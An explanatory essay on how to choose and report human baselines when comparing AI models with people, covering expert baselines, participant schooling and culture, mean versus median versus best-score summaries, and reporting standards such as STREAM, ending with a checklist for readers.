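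Giving the experts a few hours to read the literature makes sense because the model has probably read much of it. They can't read as much in that time, but they are less likely to lose because they missed one well-known paper. People and models then had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time, and the same AI programmer carried out their experiments. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which makes them the wrong baseline for a company choosing between a model and its staff, who may well use AI every day.

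At least two experts tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each became the baseline. The main score is a "compute multiplier". If the baseline takes 20 hours of computing to reach a certain result and the model takes 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Using the best expert attempt on each task makes this result more convincing. With three equally able experts per task, the best score would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above their mean by chance. The model's multiplier doesn't have this advantage because it is an average over six runs per task. Opus 5.5 therefore beat a set of top results that no single expert had produced in full.

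The same baseline is much less suitable for showing that a model is worse than experts, because it uses the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly below this baseline, with a multiplier of 0.84 (the interval, 0.45 to 1.78, also includes a win), but it may well have done better than the typical expert. Publishing every expert's result would let readers check whether it did.

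### Schooling as prior exposure

Education can have a large effect on performance, even on puzzles that seem to need no special knowledge. In *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2024) taught adults a reasoning technique based on Sudoku. The short tutorial used a narrow range of examples and explained people's mistakes. Those who mastered the technique did so within a few trials and generalized well to puzzles outside that range.

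Fewer than half of the participants in the Sudoku study found a valid strategy, so it is not a good example of people learning quickly from very little. Participants who had completed algebra and geometry at high school were more likely to succeed. Sudoku needs no algebra, but mathematics lessons give people years of practice at following abstract rules and checking that each step is valid. Someone with that practice may find the tutorial much more familiar than someone without it.

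The association doesn't prove that the lessons caused the success, because people who are good at abstract reasoning may take more mathematics in the first place. A stronger study would teach mathematics to some people, chosen at random, and later test everyone on the puzzles. Until then, researchers who compare a model with people on abstract puzzles should at least record participants' schooling and report results separately for people with more and less of it. If the model beats one group and loses to the other, the claim that people generalize better is too broad.

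### Where the participants grew up

Even simple visual judgements can differ between societies. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) reviews comparisons of people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies with people from elsewhere. One comparison used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines seem different in length because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers from the Kalahari were hardly affected by the illusion.

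One explanation is that people who grow up among square rooms and straight edges learn to read such angles as signs of depth. Researchers still dispute this, but the difference between the groups complicates comparisons with machines whatever its cause. If a network's responses showed the illusion, they would resemble the students' responses but not the foragers', so whether the network "sees as humans do" would depend on who took part.

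Henrich and colleagues argue that some findings hold across very different societies and others don't, and that researchers can't tell which without testing more than one society. They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Recent comparisons with AI often draw on similarly narrow groups. For example, ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco. The results may hold elsewhere, particularly for games built from core knowledge, but people who have rarely used a computer might need more actions just to learn the format.

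### Mean, median or best

Once researchers have chosen the people, they still have to turn many scores into one baseline. Suppose five people try ten puzzles:

| Person | Puzzles solved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | 1 to 9 | 90% |
| Ben | 1 to 7, and 10 | 80% |
| Carla | 1 to 4 | 40% |
| Dev | 1 to 3 | 30% |
| Emil | 1, 2 and 5 | 30% |

A model solves five puzzles and scores 50%. There are at least four ways to compare it with the group:

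| Human baseline | Value | The model is | Suitable for asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 54% | Slightly worse | How many puzzles a randomly chosen person would solve |
| Median | 40% | Better | Whether the model beats a typical person |
| Best person | 90% | Much worse | Whether any one person can do better |
| Best per item | 100% | Much worse | Whether somebody can solve each puzzle |

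The model beats three of the five people but scores below the group's average of 54%. Nobody in the group scored close to that average, because it combines two very different kinds of result. Suppose Asha and Ben are the two who studied mathematics. They average 85%, and the other three average 33%. A sample with four people like Asha and Ben and one like the others would average about 75%, so the model could go from nearly average to far below average just because the researchers recruited at a university.

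The sample is also small. The standard error of the mean is about 13 points, so a 4-point gap between the model and the mean is almost no evidence of a real difference.

The two "best" figures also rise with the number of people, for the same reason that a very hard game is more likely to get into ARC-AGI-3 when more people try it. If researchers use best per item as a baseline, they should score the model the same way. If five runs of the model solved eight different puzzles between them, the fair comparison would be 100% with 80% rather than with 50%.

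### What studies should report, and what they leave out

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) review 115 human baselines and argue that most lack the rigor and documentation needed to support claims that a model is "superhuman". They provide a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines. Developers often describe a model as above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were, a problem that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also discuss in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

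STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but most of its requirements for human baselines would suit any subject. Under the standard, developers should describe who the participants were and how they recruited them, give statistics on participants' performance, explain any differences between the human test and the model's test, and describe how they got participants to perform well. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues note that the standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could meet it in full with a badly chosen group, but readers could then see the problem.

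Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to check three model reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. No report met more than about half of the applicable criteria for any test, even counting partly met criteria. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so its readers couldn't tell how the model compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and roughly the same on the others.

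But one of the added scores isn't a fair match. On a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, the experts had to select every correct statement, while Gemini had to pick a single answer. Reed and colleagues point out this difference and report that OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find all the correct ones. Part of any lead over the experts on that test could therefore come from the easier format, so a developer should describe the human test as fully as the model's. Reports on visual tests have similar gaps, since only one of the 49 human baselines that Kang and colleagues found came with a screen resolution.

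### A checklist for readers

Someone judging a published comparison can work through these questions:

1. **Who were the people?** Look for their number, jobs, schooling and country, and how the researchers found them. "Humans" or "experts" alone is not enough.
2. **Do they suit the claim?** A claim about replacing staff needs the staff. A claim about people in general needs a broad sample, and a claim about learning needs people whose relevant experience is known or matched.
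3. **What preparation did they have?** This includes paid reading, practice and earlier items in the same session, as well as anything similar the model received.
4. **Did both sides take the same test?** Check the items, answer format, time limit, tools and scoring.
5. **What happened to failed attempts?** Dropping them can make tasks look shorter or people look better. Counting them all can make people look worse if they had little reason to continue.
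6. **Which summary figure is the baseline?** If it is the best of several people, check whether the model also got several attempts.
7. **Would another reasonable choice reverse the result?** If individual scores are available, recalculate the comparison with the mean, the median and the best person, and look at the margin of error. If they aren't, a narrow win for either side is weak evidence.
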